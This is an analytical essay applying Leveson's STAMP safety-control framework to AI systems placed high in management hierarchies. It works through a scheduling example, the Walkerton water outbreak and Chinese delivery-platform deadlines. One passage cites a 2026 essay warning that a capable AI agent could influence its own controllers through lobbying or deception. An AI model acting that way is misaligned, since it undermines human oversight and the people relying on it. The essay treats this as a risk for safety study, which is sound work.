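# AI Systems as Supervisors and Managers in Safety Control Structures

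## How safety control structures work and what an AI near the top of one does

A safety control structure is the hierarchy of people, organisations and machines that keeps a hazardous activity within safe limits. In commercial aviation, the hierarchy runs from the legislature that passes air safety law, through the regulator and the airline's managers, down to the pilots, the autopilot and the aircraft. Each level sets limits on the level below and learns from the reports it sends back. The concept is part of STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model developed by Nancy Leveson, an engineer and computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Safety engineers use STAMP to explain accidents and a companion method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), to look for hazards before a system goes into service.

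Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, described people moving into higher-level decision-making while automation carried out their decisions. AI systems now make some of those higher-level decisions. They divide work among other programs, set people's hours and pace of work, check conduct against rules, and draft rules. Errors by an AI in such a position do harm only through the people and machines that carry out its instructions, so the people best placed to notice an error may have no power to correct it.

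### Accidents as failures of control

Older accident models mostly describe a chain of events. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, and the weakened tank bursts under pressure, injuring someone with its fragments. Prevention then means breaking the chain with a thicker wall, a spare part or a barrier. Leveson objects that many modern accidents involve no broken part. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander because sensors on the landing legs gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. The software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers knew the sensors could give false signals, but nobody had put this into the software requirements, so the sensors and the software both worked as specified.

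In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2012) treats safety as a property of a whole system. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a bench, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. The same is true of people's actions, since a flight crew can carry out a landing procedure perfectly at an airport where that procedure is dangerous.

In STAMP, an accident means that a safety constraint did not hold. A safety constraint is a limit on behaviour needed to prevent losses, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Controllers enforce these constraints. A controller is any person, organisation or program that directs a process and receives information about it. According to control theory, a controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. This process model consists of a person's beliefs or a program's stored values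 and rules. A thermostat's model needs only a temperature, a set point and perhaps a rule or two, while air traffic control needs a very large model.

Feedback, the information that travels up to a controller about the effects of its actions, keeps the process model current. When the model is wrong, a controller can follow its procedure correctly and still give a disastrous order. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, for example, left the mooring wrongly believing that the car-deck doors were shut. Sometimes the feedback itself is wrong. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators commanded a valve to move and the panel indicated that it had, because the wiring registered only that power had reached the valve.

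### From the legislature to the physical process

Leveson's general diagram of a regulated industry has two such hierarchies side by side, one for developing a product and one for operating it. The operating side looks roughly like this.

| Level | What it sends down | What comes back up |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Laws | Government reports, hearings, news of accidents |
| Regulators, courts, insurers, unions, industry bodies | Regulations, standards, certification, penalties | Incident reports, maintenance and operations reports, whistleblowers' complaints |
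| Company management | Safety policy, standards, resources | Operations reports |
| Operations management | Work instructions | Problem reports, audit reports, requests for changes |
| Human operators and automated controllers | Commands to machinery | Sensor readings |

The physical process, such as an aircraft in flight, a reactor or a water main, is at the bottom of the hierarchy. Instructions become more detailed as they move down. For example, a government standard may require a hazard analysis and leave the method to the designers. Information becomes less detailed as it moves up. In Leveson's example of an oil company, a refinery's manager may need to know the state of its safety equipment and the training of its staff, while the chief executive works with much less detail about each refinery but a broader view of all of them.

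Upper levels also change their constraints much more slowly than lower levels act, which is called time-scale separation. An operator acts in seconds or minutes, while a standard can take years to change. *Engineering a Safer World* mostly treats this slowness as a problem, since standards can fall behind the technology they govern. A common remedy is to give lower levels more discretion, because they get their information sooner.

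### Issuing a constraint and acting physically

A high-level controller issues goals, rules, allocations or approvals to other controllers. An aircraft's brake control unit works at a lower level. It sends a braking command, the wheels slow, and sensors report the new wheel speed back to it. NASA's chief engineer is a high-level controller. After the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority, separate from the shuttle programme's management, and made the chief engineer responsible for technical standards and exceptions to them. An MIT group applied STPA to the new body and listed four dangers in the duty of maintaining standards. Nobody might write the standard, the standard might be inadequate, outside pressure might weaken it, or it might stay the same while the environment changes. Each danger would affect a spacecraft indirectly, through engineers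 who design to the standard, on several projects and perhaps years later.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) counts indirect influence of this kind as control, even when a manager is only assigning priorities. It also warns against confusing control with obedience. Air traffic control has authority over pilots, but a pilot may disobey an instruction in order to keep the flight safe. A good analysis allows for the possibility that people won't follow instructions.

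The central step of STPA is a search for unsafe control actions. An unsafe control action is one that, given or withheld in a particular context, leads to a hazard, and a hazard is a state of the system that produces a loss if surrounding conditions are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas give four ways for a control action to be unsafe, and hold that the list is provably complete:

- the controller does not give an action that safety requires;
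- it gives an action that creates a hazard;
- it gives a potentially safe action too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops an action too soon or keeps it up too long.

Their examples come from aircraft brakes, where an automatic braking command is right on landing and dangerous during take-off. The same types occur one level up. In an invented example, a scheduling AI sets the rotas for a haulage firm's 400 drivers. The firm's safety constraint is that nobody starts a shift without 11 hours of rest, and time on call does not count because the phone may ring. The AI's process model wrongly counts on-call time as rest. If a driver finishes at 18:00, is on call until 02:00 and starts again at 06:00, the AI records 12 hours of rest when the driver has had only four.

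| Type of unsafe control action | In the rota |
|---|---|
| Required action missing | The AI orders no recovery time after an evening on call |
| Hazardous action given | The AI assigns a 06:00 shift to a driver who was on call until 02:00 |
| Wrong time or order | The AI places a rest day before the on-call evening and a long shift straight after it, or sends a corrected rota at 07:00, when the driver is already on the road |
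| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The AI ends a rest period after four real hours, or leaves a temporary holiday rota in force for weeks after the holiday |

The right-hand column leaves out the miscounting. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to describe an unsafe action by the actual conditions, here that the driver was on call until 02:00, and to record the faulty process model separately as its cause. This is useful because a different cause, such as a depot that never logged the on-call evening, could produce the same bad shift and would need a different fix.

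How much harm the mistake can do depends heavily on whether people below the AI catch it. Suppose that all 400 drivers have an on-call evening in the coming week. Some will refuse the early shift, and some depot managers will notice the problem and swap it. If people on the spot catch the error for any one driver with probability *c*, then about *N*(1 − *c*) of *N* drivers will still drive tired. With *c* = 0.9, that is 400 × 0.1, or 40 drivers. With *c* = 0.1, the same mistake leaves 360 driving tired, nine times as many.

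### Five predictions

STAMP lists the general ways a control loop can go wrong: bad instructions from above, flawed procedures, wrong process models, missing or delayed feedback, commands that nobody carries out, and poor coordination between controllers. The list suggests five things to expect when a controller high in the structure is flawed.

1. The error reaches everything beneath the controller, while the lower parts work as told. In STAMP every controller except the topmost takes instructions from another, and those instructions can be wrong or incomplete. In 1994 two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighter pilots used jam-resistant radios and had a list of aircraft types for which they should switch to an ordinary channel. The Black Hawks needed the ordinary channel and were missing from the list, so they could not hear the fighters'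 broadcasts. Leveson finds several other causes of the shootdown, but this one has the expected form: a pilot who followed the list exactly was out of radio contact with every Black Hawk in the zone. Likewise, in the haulage firm, the depots can print and staff the rota without a slip and still send out tired drivers. A case would count against the prediction if the harm came mainly from lower levels departing from sound instructions.

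2. Aggregated feedback hides the error. Aggregated feedback is feedback that someone or something has averaged, scored or summarised before it reaches the controller. Leveson cites a principle of system theory that no control system performs better than its measuring channel, though she does not say outright that averages conceal mistakes. Arithmetic supplies the missing step. Take the better case above, in which 40 drivers get four hours of rest and the other 360 get 12. Average rest across the firm is 11.2 hours, which is above the limit of 11, so a manager who sees only the average sees compliance. If the report uses the AI's own definition of rest, it will show 12 hours for everybody, and no amount of detail will help.

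3. Constraints change faster than their effects become known, or corrections come too late. Both follow from delay in the feedback. Crashes among tired drivers are rare, and a firm may need months of figures to see a rise. If the AI revises its rules every week, a bad quarter reflects a dozen different sets of rules and nobody can tell which one did the damage. (Control theory has exact results on how delay destabilises a loop.) The late correction needs no fast-moving software at all. Leveson describes a chemical company that had judged a catalyst inert in the 1970s. The composition of the catalyst and the way it was made changed over the years, and two explosions followed at the company's plants. Its engineers then designed another plant on the old assumption, and that plant had a serious accident too.

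4. Lower levels that obey, or that share the flaw, stop catching it. This prediction concerns the size of *c*. Local correction depends on somebody being willing to depart from an instruction and having an independent reason to do so. Penalties for refusing shifts remove the willingness. Shared data remove the independence: if the depot's checking software reads rest hours from the scheduler's own database, it will approve every bad shift. Engineers know the second problem as common-cause failure. The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon's well had redundant units that could all fail in the same way. Common causes matter even when the average looks good. If 400 people check their own rotas independently and each succeeds nine times in ten, the number exposed will be 40, give or take about six. If one shared check works nine times in ten and otherwise misses everything, the average is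 still 40, but the outcome is either no drivers or all 400.

5. Nobody is responsible for revising the constraint itself. Among the basic causes of accidents in STAMP are duties that no one holds and duties that several controllers each take to be someone else's. A Milstar satellite and its launcher were lost to a typing error in the flight data because each group involved in testing assumed that another group had run the software with the real data. With rules the gap is harder to see, since plenty of people are responsible for applying them. The MIT group found one in NASA's new authority. Engineers could raise technical worries through officials called warrant holders, but the plan gave them no route for a worry about the warrant holders. In the haulage firm a depot manager can swap a shift, the software supplier can fix a crash, and the personnel office owns the written policy on rest.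 Changing what the program counts as rest may be nobody's job.

Some of these patterns may be more likely with an AI manager than a human one, because one program can replace many managers and revise rules with almost no effort, and copies of one model can work at several levels at once. A 2026 essay by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, titled after Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, notes that when AI takes over research and development work, fewer humans take part. This means fewer potential whistleblowers, less internal scrutiny and possibly more single points of failure. The essay adds that a capable AI agent can influence the levels meant to control it, such as by lobbying or deception. None of the five predictions requires this, and the scheduling AI in the example has a bad definition but no aims of its own.

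### What supports the predictions, and the case against them

All five predictions are inferences from STAMP's general causal factors, and neither Leveson's book nor the handbook states them as findings about AI. Work that applies STAMP to AI has mostly looked at the opposite arrangement. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (December 2025), Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues model a human controller above a process that contains an AI. They exclude automated AI controllers and the higher layers of management, and leave systems with multiple AI agents or mixed human-AI controllers to future work. One of their expectations bears on the third prediction: unsafe actions involving timing and duration will be especially hard to deal with, because AI and human controllers can work at very different speeds.

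The evidence for using STPA on organisations is encouraging but thin. NASA's own experts, using a conventional method, found about 100 risks in the Independent Technical Authority. The MIT group, working separately with STPA, found about 250, including all of NASA's. Leveson concedes that nobody can tell whether NASA's experts missed the others or considered and dropped them, and that analysts have tried the method far less on management than on machinery. STPA is a worst-case method by design, so it finds ways a structure can fail but does not estimate how often it will. The predictions therefore describe how a failure would unfold once a high-level controller has gone wrong, but do not show whether AI controllers go wrong more often than people do.

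There is a good argument that a high position is an advantage. Leveson and Thomas use air traffic to introduce the idea of control. If every airline chose its own times and routes, too many aircraft would converge on Chicago or Heathrow at five in the afternoon, and a controller above them all makes the system both safer and more productive. They also describe how Paul O'Neill became chief executive of Alcoa in the late 1980s and announced that his main goal was zero injuries. Profits reached a record within a year, and Alcoa became one of the safest companies in the world. This example shows that a constraint set at the top coincided with gains throughout a company, but it covers only one company and one admired leader, with no comparison group, so it proves little about how much of the improvement came from the top.

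Suppose 20 human dispatchers replaced the AI in the haulage example, each responsible for 20 drivers and each with the same probability *p* of misunderstanding the rest rule that the AI had. The expected number of drivers with bad rotas is 400*p* under either arrangement. But the AI gets all 400 rotas wrong or none, while each mistaken dispatcher affects only 20 drivers, if the dispatchers err independently. The AI's mistake is also easier to fix, because one edit to its definition of rest corrects every rota at the next issue, whereas somebody would have to find and retrain each mistaken dispatcher. So the AI may well be the better choice if its error rate is lower or if someone notices its mistakes quickly. Predictions 2 to 5 all give reasons to doubt that anyone would notice quickly, and settling the argument requires evidence about them. AI could also help people notice mistakes. The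 2026 essay *Engineering a Safer World* suggests using it to trace the activity of other AI systems and to give slow regulators earlier warning, though it offers these as opportunities and reports no results.

Human managers are also flawed controllers. Before the losses of *Challenger* and *Columbia*, risk at NASA rose so gradually that nobody noticed, and confidence rose with it because there had been no recent accident. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, a series of cost-saving decisions cut refrigeration, maintenance and staff until, in Leveson's account, almost any slip could have set off the 1984 disaster. The derivation of the five predictions doesn't assume that the flawed controller is a machine, so if the predictions are right, they should also hold for ministries, regulators and managers. They can therefore be tested against accidents from before modern AI.

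## Walkerton, 2000: a safety failure that began in the upper levels

In May 2000, bacteria from cattle manure got into the drinking water of Walkerton, a town of 4,800 people in Ontario, Canada. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill. The provincial government appointed a judge, Dennis O'Connor, to hold a public inquiry, and Nancy Leveson's group at MIT later used his findings to demonstrate STAMP. Every controller in the case was a person or an organisation, so Walkerton tests whether the five predictions hold for a hierarchy without AI.

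### How the bacteria reached the taps

*Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (O'Connor, 2002) traces the contamination to Well 5, one of the town's three wells. The well drew water from only 5 to 8 metres down, in fractured rock that let surface water in quickly. In late April a nearby farmer had spread manure, following accepted practice. Between 8 and 12 May, 134 mm of rain fell and carried bacteria from the manure, mainly *E. coli* O157:H7 and *Campylobacter jejuni*, into the well.

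The town relied on chlorine to kill bacteria. Provincial guidelines required operators to add enough for 0.5 milligrams per litre to remain after 15 minutes. This chlorine residual keeps disinfecting the water in the pipes. Measuring it also helps operators detect when something in the water is using up the chlorine, because the residual then disappears. Walkerton's operators routinely added too little chlorine. On 13 and 14 May, the utility's foreman, Frank Koebel, visited Well 5 and wrote invented figures in the log instead of measuring the residual. The utility's staff had done the same on most days for more than 20 years.

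On 15 May his brother Stan, the general manager, switched on Well 7, learned that it had no chlorinator and left it running for four days. On 17 May a private laboratory told him, and nobody else, that water samples from two days earlier contained *E. coli*. When the regional health unit, which was investigating sick children, asked him about the water on 19 May, he said it was "okay". O'Connor concludes that he was hiding the use of Well 7, which had not caused the outbreak. On 21 May, after a hospital laboratory had confirmed *E. coli* in a patient, the health unit advised residents to boil their water. It learned of the earlier water tests only on 23 May. Twenty-seven people developed haemolytic uraemic syndrome, a complication that can cause kidney failure.

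### From the cabinet to the well

*A Systems Theoretic Approach to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, Daouk et al., 2003) begins with one overall safety constraint, that the structure must prevent the public's exposure to contaminated water. Each level had to enforce its own part of that constraint.

| Level | Constraint | What the controller believed | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provincial government | Fund regulators adequately and assess the risks of changes | The risks of budget cuts were manageable | Any monitoring of what the cuts and privatisation did to water safety |
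| Ministry of the Environment | Inspect water systems, enforce standards, re-evaluate old wells | Utilities were complying better than they were | Full test results and follow-up inspections |
| Private laboratory | Report bad results to the utility, the ministry and health officials | Results were confidential to the client | Any check by the ministry on whether it was reporting |
| Regional health unit | Follow up bad results and warn the public | Bad results would reach it, and Stan Koebel was truthful | Recent test results; the newest on file were over two years old |
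| Utility's elected commissioners | Oversee the running of the waterworks | The manager would put problems right | Any check on the manager's word |
| Utility's managers and staff | Add enough chlorine and measure the residual | The untreated water was safe to drink | The chlorine readings they did not take |

Leveson and colleagues find no physical failure at the bottom of the control structure. The well worked as built, but its design could not keep contaminants out in very heavy rain.

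In February 1996, the provincial cabinet approved a $200.8 million cut to the Ministry of the Environment's budget over two years. O'Connor recounts in *The Ministry of the Environment Budget Reductions*, a chapter of the inquiry's full report, that central government offices had set the target without asking whether the ministry could still meet its legal duties. The ministry warned in its plan that improper or illegal actions might go undetected and that health risks might rise. It left these warnings out of the version it published. Ministers and the premier testified that they had thought the risks manageable, but the inquiry found no analysis of how large they were or how anyone would manage them.

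The ministry lost more than 750 employees, over 30% of its staff. Leveson and colleagues give a higher figure, 900 out of 2,400. *Applying STAMP in Accident Analysis*, a workshop version of the study by Leveson, Daouk and colleagues, names a magazine article by a local farmer as a source alongside the inquiry, which may explain the difference. The inquiry's figure is safer to use because it comes from evidence at its hearings.

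Some of the ministry's failures began long before the cuts. It approved Well 5 in 1979 without any operating conditions, although officials knew that surface water might contaminate it. By 1992 it routinely attached conditions to new approvals. In 1994 it amended its guidelines to require continuous monitoring of chlorine and turbidity (cloudiness) at wells of this kind. The ministry did not review existing approvals to see which wells the new requirement covered.

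Inspectors visited Walkerton in 1991, 1995 and 1998 and treated Well 5 as a secure source each time, because nobody had told them to consult the ministry's files on it. They also had no instructions to read the utility's daily logs, which would have exposed the invented readings. The 1998 inspector reported *E. coli* in treated water and too little chlorine, but two years and three months later the ministry had not scheduled a follow-up. By then its local office had an average of 7.7 hours a year for each of the 54 municipal water systems in its district. The inquiry found no direct evidence that the cuts caused the missed visit, since the number of staff in that office had barely fallen. O'Connor concludes only that the cuts made a visit less likely.

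The 1998 report also went to the utility's commissioners, the town council and the local public health inspector. The commissioners, who dealt mostly with finances, accepted Stan Koebel's promise to fix the problems. The council relied on the commissioners. The health inspector filed the report and assumed the ministry would act.

The cuts had a more direct effect through the laboratories. Until 1996, government laboratories tested most towns' water. Under a provincial guideline, a laboratory with a bad result notified the ministry, and the ministry notified the local medical officer of health, who could tell people to boil their water. *The Failure to Enact a Notification Regulation*, another chapter of the inquiry's report, describes officials' plan to move testing to private firms over two to three years. The government elected in 1995 shortened the transition to two months and left the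 guideline without legal force. By contrast, private laboratories that tested blood or stool samples already had to report certain diseases within 24 hours by law.

Walkerton's first private laboratory followed the guideline voluntarily. According to Leveson and colleagues, it warned the ministry five times between January and April 2000 about coliform bacteria, a sign that surface water was getting in. Ministry staff phoned the utility, accepted its assurances and did not tell the medical officer, so missing feedback only partly explains the failure. At the end of April the town switched to A&L Canada Laboratories, which had never tested a public utility's drinking water for bacteria and did not know of the guideline. Its manager testified that he would have told only his client anyway, because of the firm's confidentiality policy.

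### Were the operators the main cause?

At the inquiry, the provincial government argued that Stan Koebel was the sole cause of the disaster. Leveson and colleagues have heard much the same argument from listeners at their talks, usually employees of regulators or accident investigation bodies. If this argument is right, Walkerton counts against the first prediction. The operators did depart from sound instructions. They knew that their practices broke the guidelines, and they had begun falsifying records long before the budget cuts.

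O'Connor estimated what would have happened if various people had acted differently.

| Change | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitors at Well 5 | No outbreak |
| Daily measurement of the chlorine residual | An outbreak, but very probably a much smaller one |
| Advice to boil water on 19 May | 300 to 400 fewer illnesses, very probably no fewer deaths |
| Advice to boil water on 18 May | 400 to 500 fewer illnesses, possibly one death fewer |

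Stan Koebel's silence therefore accounts for roughly 13% to 17% of the illnesses, or 300 to 400 cases. A law requiring the laboratory to notify health officials would have prevented the same cases even if he had said nothing.

The effect of proper chlorination is harder to assess. O'Connor writes that a residual of 0.5 milligrams per litre, if the operators had maintained it throughout, would for practical purposes have prevented the outbreak. But he also thinks the contamination was probably heavy enough to overwhelm the dose that would normally produce that residual. Setting the correct dose would therefore probably not have kept bacteria out of the pipes without a person or instrument to detect the loss of the residual.

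Continuous monitors would have done this without relying on the Koebels. O'Connor assumes that the ministry would have required an alarm and probably an automatic shut-off, since nobody staffed the well around the clock. He holds the ministry responsible for the lack of monitors because the operators lacked the training to see that Well 5 needed them. In the chapter *The Role of the Ministry of the Environment*, he rejects the government's argument "completely", but insists that the ministry's failures do not excuse the operators.

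These estimates are one judge's conclusions. Leveson and colleagues took most of their facts from him, so their agreement does not independently confirm them. Still, his reasoning about the monitors is specific and hard to fault. The operators' misconduct made the outbreak larger, and the ministry's omission left the well without the one safeguard that would have stopped it. The requirement for monitors dates from 1994, so the most important upper-level failure was the ministry's and began two years before the cabinet's decision. The cuts then made it less likely that anyone would correct that failure.

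### How the five predictions fare

Walkerton only partly supports the first prediction, that an error high up reaches everything below while the lower parts work as told. The prediction fits the laboratory well. A&L tested the samples accurately and followed confidentiality procedures that outside auditors had approved, yet its warning reached only the man who concealed it. Every other town that used a private laboratory ran the same risk. The prediction does not fit the operators, who disobeyed a sound rule. The ministry also erred mostly by omission, the first of the four types of unsafe control action, and gave the operators no bad order to carry out.

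Walkerton offers little support for the second prediction, about aggregated feedback. The feedback there was usually absent or false, and nobody had averaged it. The closest example is a January 1997 email in which a ministry supervisor in another town wrote that reports of unsafe water had "dropped dramatically" since the government laboratories stopped testing. He understood that the private laboratories were not reporting. But anyone who saw only the totals could have concluded that Ontario's water was getting cleaner, though the inquiry does not describe anybody making that mistake.

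The timing fits the third prediction closely. The province reorganised water testing in two months, while the ministry normally inspected each water system every four years. A town could switch from a laboratory that reported bad results to one that did not, and the ministry might not find out until the next inspection. Walkerton made this switch a few weeks before the outbreak. The correction also came late. The Ministry of Health surveyed medical officers in 1995 because bad results were not always reaching them, but the province did not make notification compulsory until August 2000.

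The fourth prediction concerns lower levels that obey or share the flaw. Stan Koebel did not know that *E. coli* could kill, and neither did several of the ministry's local officers. The health unit's checks relied on him, because all four of its calls about the water on 19 and 20 May went to him. On 20 May, a utility worker anonymously phoned the ministry's emergency line to report failed tests, and the staff followed up by calling Stan Koebel. People who did not depend on his word responded better. A care home began boiling its water or using bottled water on 19 May, and the health unit finally acted on a patient's test from the hospital.

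The record is unusually detailed on the fifth prediction, that nobody is responsible for revising the constraint. In August 1997 the Minister of Health asked the Minister of the Environment to change the law, or give an assurance, so that medical officers would be told of bad results immediately. The reply, in November, was that the guideline already covered this and that a joint committee could consider it. The committee met once that year and twice the next. In June 1998 a subcommittee proposed that laboratories notify only the owner of the waterworks, who would then tell the medical officer. In Walkerton the news would probably still have gone through Stan Koebel. The Ministry of the Environment then delayed even this proposal because of a separate change to the sampling rules. Its officials could have started work on a regulation at any time, but one of its lawyers doubted that the idea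 was "even a starter" with a government committed to reducing regulation.

Walkerton shows how errors and omissions in the upper levels can affect people who never meet those who made them. A rule that applies only to new wells, or a test result with a single recipient, would leave the same gap if a program had written the procedure. The case doesn't show how often an AI would make such mistakes, or whether it would make fewer than Ontario's officials did. It was also picked out in hindsight, and hierarchies with similar gaps but better luck with the weather seldom get a public inquiry. Ontario's hierarchy contained people who saw the problem and objected, which may not carry over to AI. One of them was Chuck Le Ber, a Ministry of Health official who repeatedly raised the missing test reports, starting in 1995. His superiors' efforts came to nothing, but if software had held his post, somebody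 would have had to design it to look for the problem and report it.

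## Delivery platforms in China: software that sets riders' deadlines

Walkerton's hierarchy consisted entirely of people and organisations, but in Chinese food delivery, software holds one of the upper positions, above millions of riders on electric scooters. The software assigns orders to riders and sets a time limit for each trip. This is algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, pace, monitor or discipline work that human managers used to direct. Two platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, had almost 98% of the market when the Carnegie Endowment (2022) wrote about them.

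The platforms' dispatch systems combine machine learning with route optimisation. They are not language models and cannot reason about whether a deadline is safe. The case is therefore good evidence about a controller with a narrow target and narrow feedback, but weaker evidence about a more capable AI that might detect the danger.

Much of what outsiders know comes from Lai's investigation *外卖骑手，困在系统里* ("Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System"), which the magazine *Renwu* published in September 2020. It draws on six months of interviews with riders, station managers and sociologists. Chuang (2020), a group that writes about labour in China, published a full English translation.

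### How an order gets its deadline

When a customer places an order, Meituan's system looks for the closest rider with the most direct route. It usually gives each rider a batch of three to five orders. A batch of five orders involves ten stops. Since the rider must collect each meal before delivering it, the software has 10!/2⁵ = 113,400 possible sequences to choose from.

The system also has to predict how long the trip will take. According to BestHub's *Advances in Machine Learning for Real‑Time Delivery at Meituan*, a third-party summary, Meituan uses riders' past location records to predict arrival times down to the building and floor. Its engineers have studied the speed of lifts. Cooking times are harder to predict, and one rider told *Renwu* that he had waited 40 minutes while a restaurant simmered a soup.

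According to Meituan's explanation, reported in Caixin Global's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021), four algorithms each estimate the delivery time, and the longest estimate becomes the basis for the scheduled arrival time. The first algorithm applies machine learning to the details of the order and to local supply and demand. The customer may see an earlier time than the rider does. In one pair of screenshots in *Renwu*, the customer expected the food at 19:12 and the rider had until 19:45, so a customer could be angry about a delivery that arrived half an hour before the rider's deadline.

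At the time of the investigation, freelance riders lost half their fee if an order was even a minute late. Riders who worked full-time for a local delivery station had punctuality targets. One in Hunan said that there was a deduction from every order once his on-time rate fell below 98%, and that the deduction doubled below 97%. The platform could also cut a station's share of the fees if its riders delivered more than 3% of orders late, and the worst tenth of stations in each region risked elimination at the end of the year.

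Riders were penalised without anyone first checking the facts. Seow and Zhang (2021), reporting for the news agency AFP, met a rider who had delivered a meal on time but lost half his earnings for it because a glitch had registered him as late. The platform usually wasn't the rider's employer either. Caixin Global's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants’ Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) explains that both companies stopped building their own workforces in 2017 and left labour-hire firms to manage the riders.

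### Shorter deadlines and injured riders

A former manager of a Meituan station told *Renwu* that he had received three notices to speed up between 2016 and 2019. The longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Lai's Chinese original and the translation give the same figures, but they rest on one man's memory. Riders also described shrinking time limits. An Ele.me rider in Beijing recalled that in October 2019 the shortest limit he had seen for two kilometres fell from 32 minutes to 30.

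Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) also reports that the industry's average delivery time fell by ten minutes over the same three years. This average better reflects the typical trip than the manager's 22-minute drop, which applies only to the upper limit for one distance.

Shanghai police recorded roughly one rider killed or injured every two days in the first half of 2017. Sina Online reported 117 crashes in the city for all of 2017, with nine deaths and 134 injuries, or one casualty every two and a half days. That count includes parcel couriers, and some of the victims may have been pedestrians, so it confirms only the scale of *Renwu*'s Shanghai figure. In Chengdu, police reported 196 rider accidents and 155 casualties in 2018.

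Both platforms responded to the article within days. Ele.me added a button that let customers offer to wait another five or ten minutes, and critics objected that this shifted responsibility to them. Meituan promised riders eight minutes of leeway, longer deadlines in bad weather and, in extreme cases, a halt to new orders. AASTOCKS's *美團(03690.HK)推五措施改進配送系統*, a financial news report from September 2020, adds that Meituan would stop counting lateness against a rider who could show that bad weather or an accident had caused it. The company also accepted that the people behind the system had to solve its problems.

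### How a deadline can tighten itself

Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had spoken to nearly 100 riders, described their traffic violations as an "inverse algorithm", a working method that the software forces on them. A rider short of time jumps a red light and arrives before the deadline. The system records the short trip but not the red light. It includes that trip in the data for its next prediction for the route, which makes the new deadline tighter. Riders then have to break more rules to meet it.

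An invented example shows how fast deadlines can shrink. Suppose riders always finish in 90% of the time allowed, and the system sets each new deadline at 105% of the time they took. Each round multiplies the deadline by 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945.

| Round | Deadline (minutes) | Riders finish in (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0 | 36.0 |
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.0 |
| 2 | 35.7 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 33.8 | 30.4 |
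| 4 | 31.9 | 28.7 |
| 5 | 30.1 | 27.1 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 25.6 |

In each round, the software allows more time than riders just took, so no single deadline looks unreasonable. A rider who needs 33 minutes when obeying traffic laws would be on time through round 3 and late from round 4 onwards. The deadline stops falling only when riders cannot or will not go any faster. If their limit is 25 minutes, the deadline settles at 105% of that, or 26 minutes and 15 seconds. The system would need a margin of at least 11% to keep the deadline at 40 minutes, because 1/0.9 is about 1.11.

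A rider who slows down alone barely changes the average and is still penalized. Riders who can't keep up may also leave, which leaves only the fast ones in the data. One rider told *Renwu* that at first he anxiously obeyed every rule and lost pay every day for lateness. Later he was rarely late, and riding against the traffic no longer bothered him much. In terms of the haulage example, the riders are the people on the spot who could correct a bad instruction, but the penalties make them unwilling to do so.

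How much of the real decline came from this loop is uncertain. The station manager received the tighter limits as three separate notices, which looks more like managers making decisions than a program drifting gradually. Better routing also genuinely saves time, and Meituan's engineers wrote in 2017 that an upgrade let four riders carry what had previously needed five. The platforms' algorithm teams refused to speak to *Renwu*, and one Meituan engineer called the information a trade secret. The loop and managers' decisions probably both contributed, with riders' recorded speeds giving managers reason to think another cut was feasible.

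Meituan's rule of taking the longest of four estimates could stop the spiral if at least one estimate is calculated from distance at a legal speed, because the deadline could then never be shorter than that estimate. If all four depend on how fast riders have recently travelled, they can fall together.

### What the calculation leaves out

The numbers that mattered most to a delivery station were orders accepted, late orders, bad reviews and complaints, not crashes or traffic violations. Wen (2022), a reporter for China's *Legal Daily*, followed a rider who had 50 minutes to collect and deliver four orders. He ran two red lights, rode the wrong way three times and repeatedly exceeded 50 kilometres an hour, twice the legal limit for his type of vehicle. He delivered the last meal just in time, so the trip was a complete success on a punctuality measure.

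Other evidence of danger never reached the platform. Riders often paid for minor injuries themselves because insurance claims took too much paperwork. After one crash, a rider asked the customer to cancel the order and bought the spilled food with his own money, which spared him a late delivery. After a van broke another rider's ankle, his account was deleted because he was no longer working enough hours, which cut off his access to the insurance claim. Police also removed evidence unintentionally, because officers who stopped riders for violations sometimes delivered the food for them and asked the customer for a five-star rating.

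This supports the prediction that aggregated feedback hides an error, in a stronger form than Walkerton did. A station could have a 98% on-time rate whether its riders were safe or reckless. The platforms did collect detailed data on what affected sales. *Faster deliveries and smarter order assignments for an on-demand meal delivery platform* (Mao, 2025) used a Chinese platform's transaction records to study how early and late deliveries affect repeat orders. Linking crashes to deadlines would require records that police, hospitals and insurers hold.

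Station managers, who worked under the software, could also make its instructions more dangerous. Meituan's system had a crude safety limit: it stopped sending orders to a rider who already had 12. In storms and on holidays, managers assigned orders by hand without that limit, and a rider might carry as many as 26. The managers did this to protect their scores, which came from the platform, so the platform is still partly at fault.

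### Did the deadlines cause the crashes?

Sun Ping considers shrinking delivery times the most important cause of the rise in rider accidents. Her interviews and *Renwu*'s make this plausible, since riders describe specific violations they committed to avoid specific penalties. The rider in the *Legal Daily* report said a late delivery could cost him more than he earned from it.

None of this is a controlled comparison, and the police counts are weak evidence about causes because they don't include the number of riders or trips, and the industry was growing quickly. Pay complicates the picture even more. Riders earned money by the order, and Meituan offered weekly bonuses for volume, such as 220 yuan for 200 orders with 97% on time. An Ele.me rider in Shanghai estimated that obeying every traffic law would halve the orders he could deliver in a day, so he would have had a reason to speed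 even with generous deadlines.

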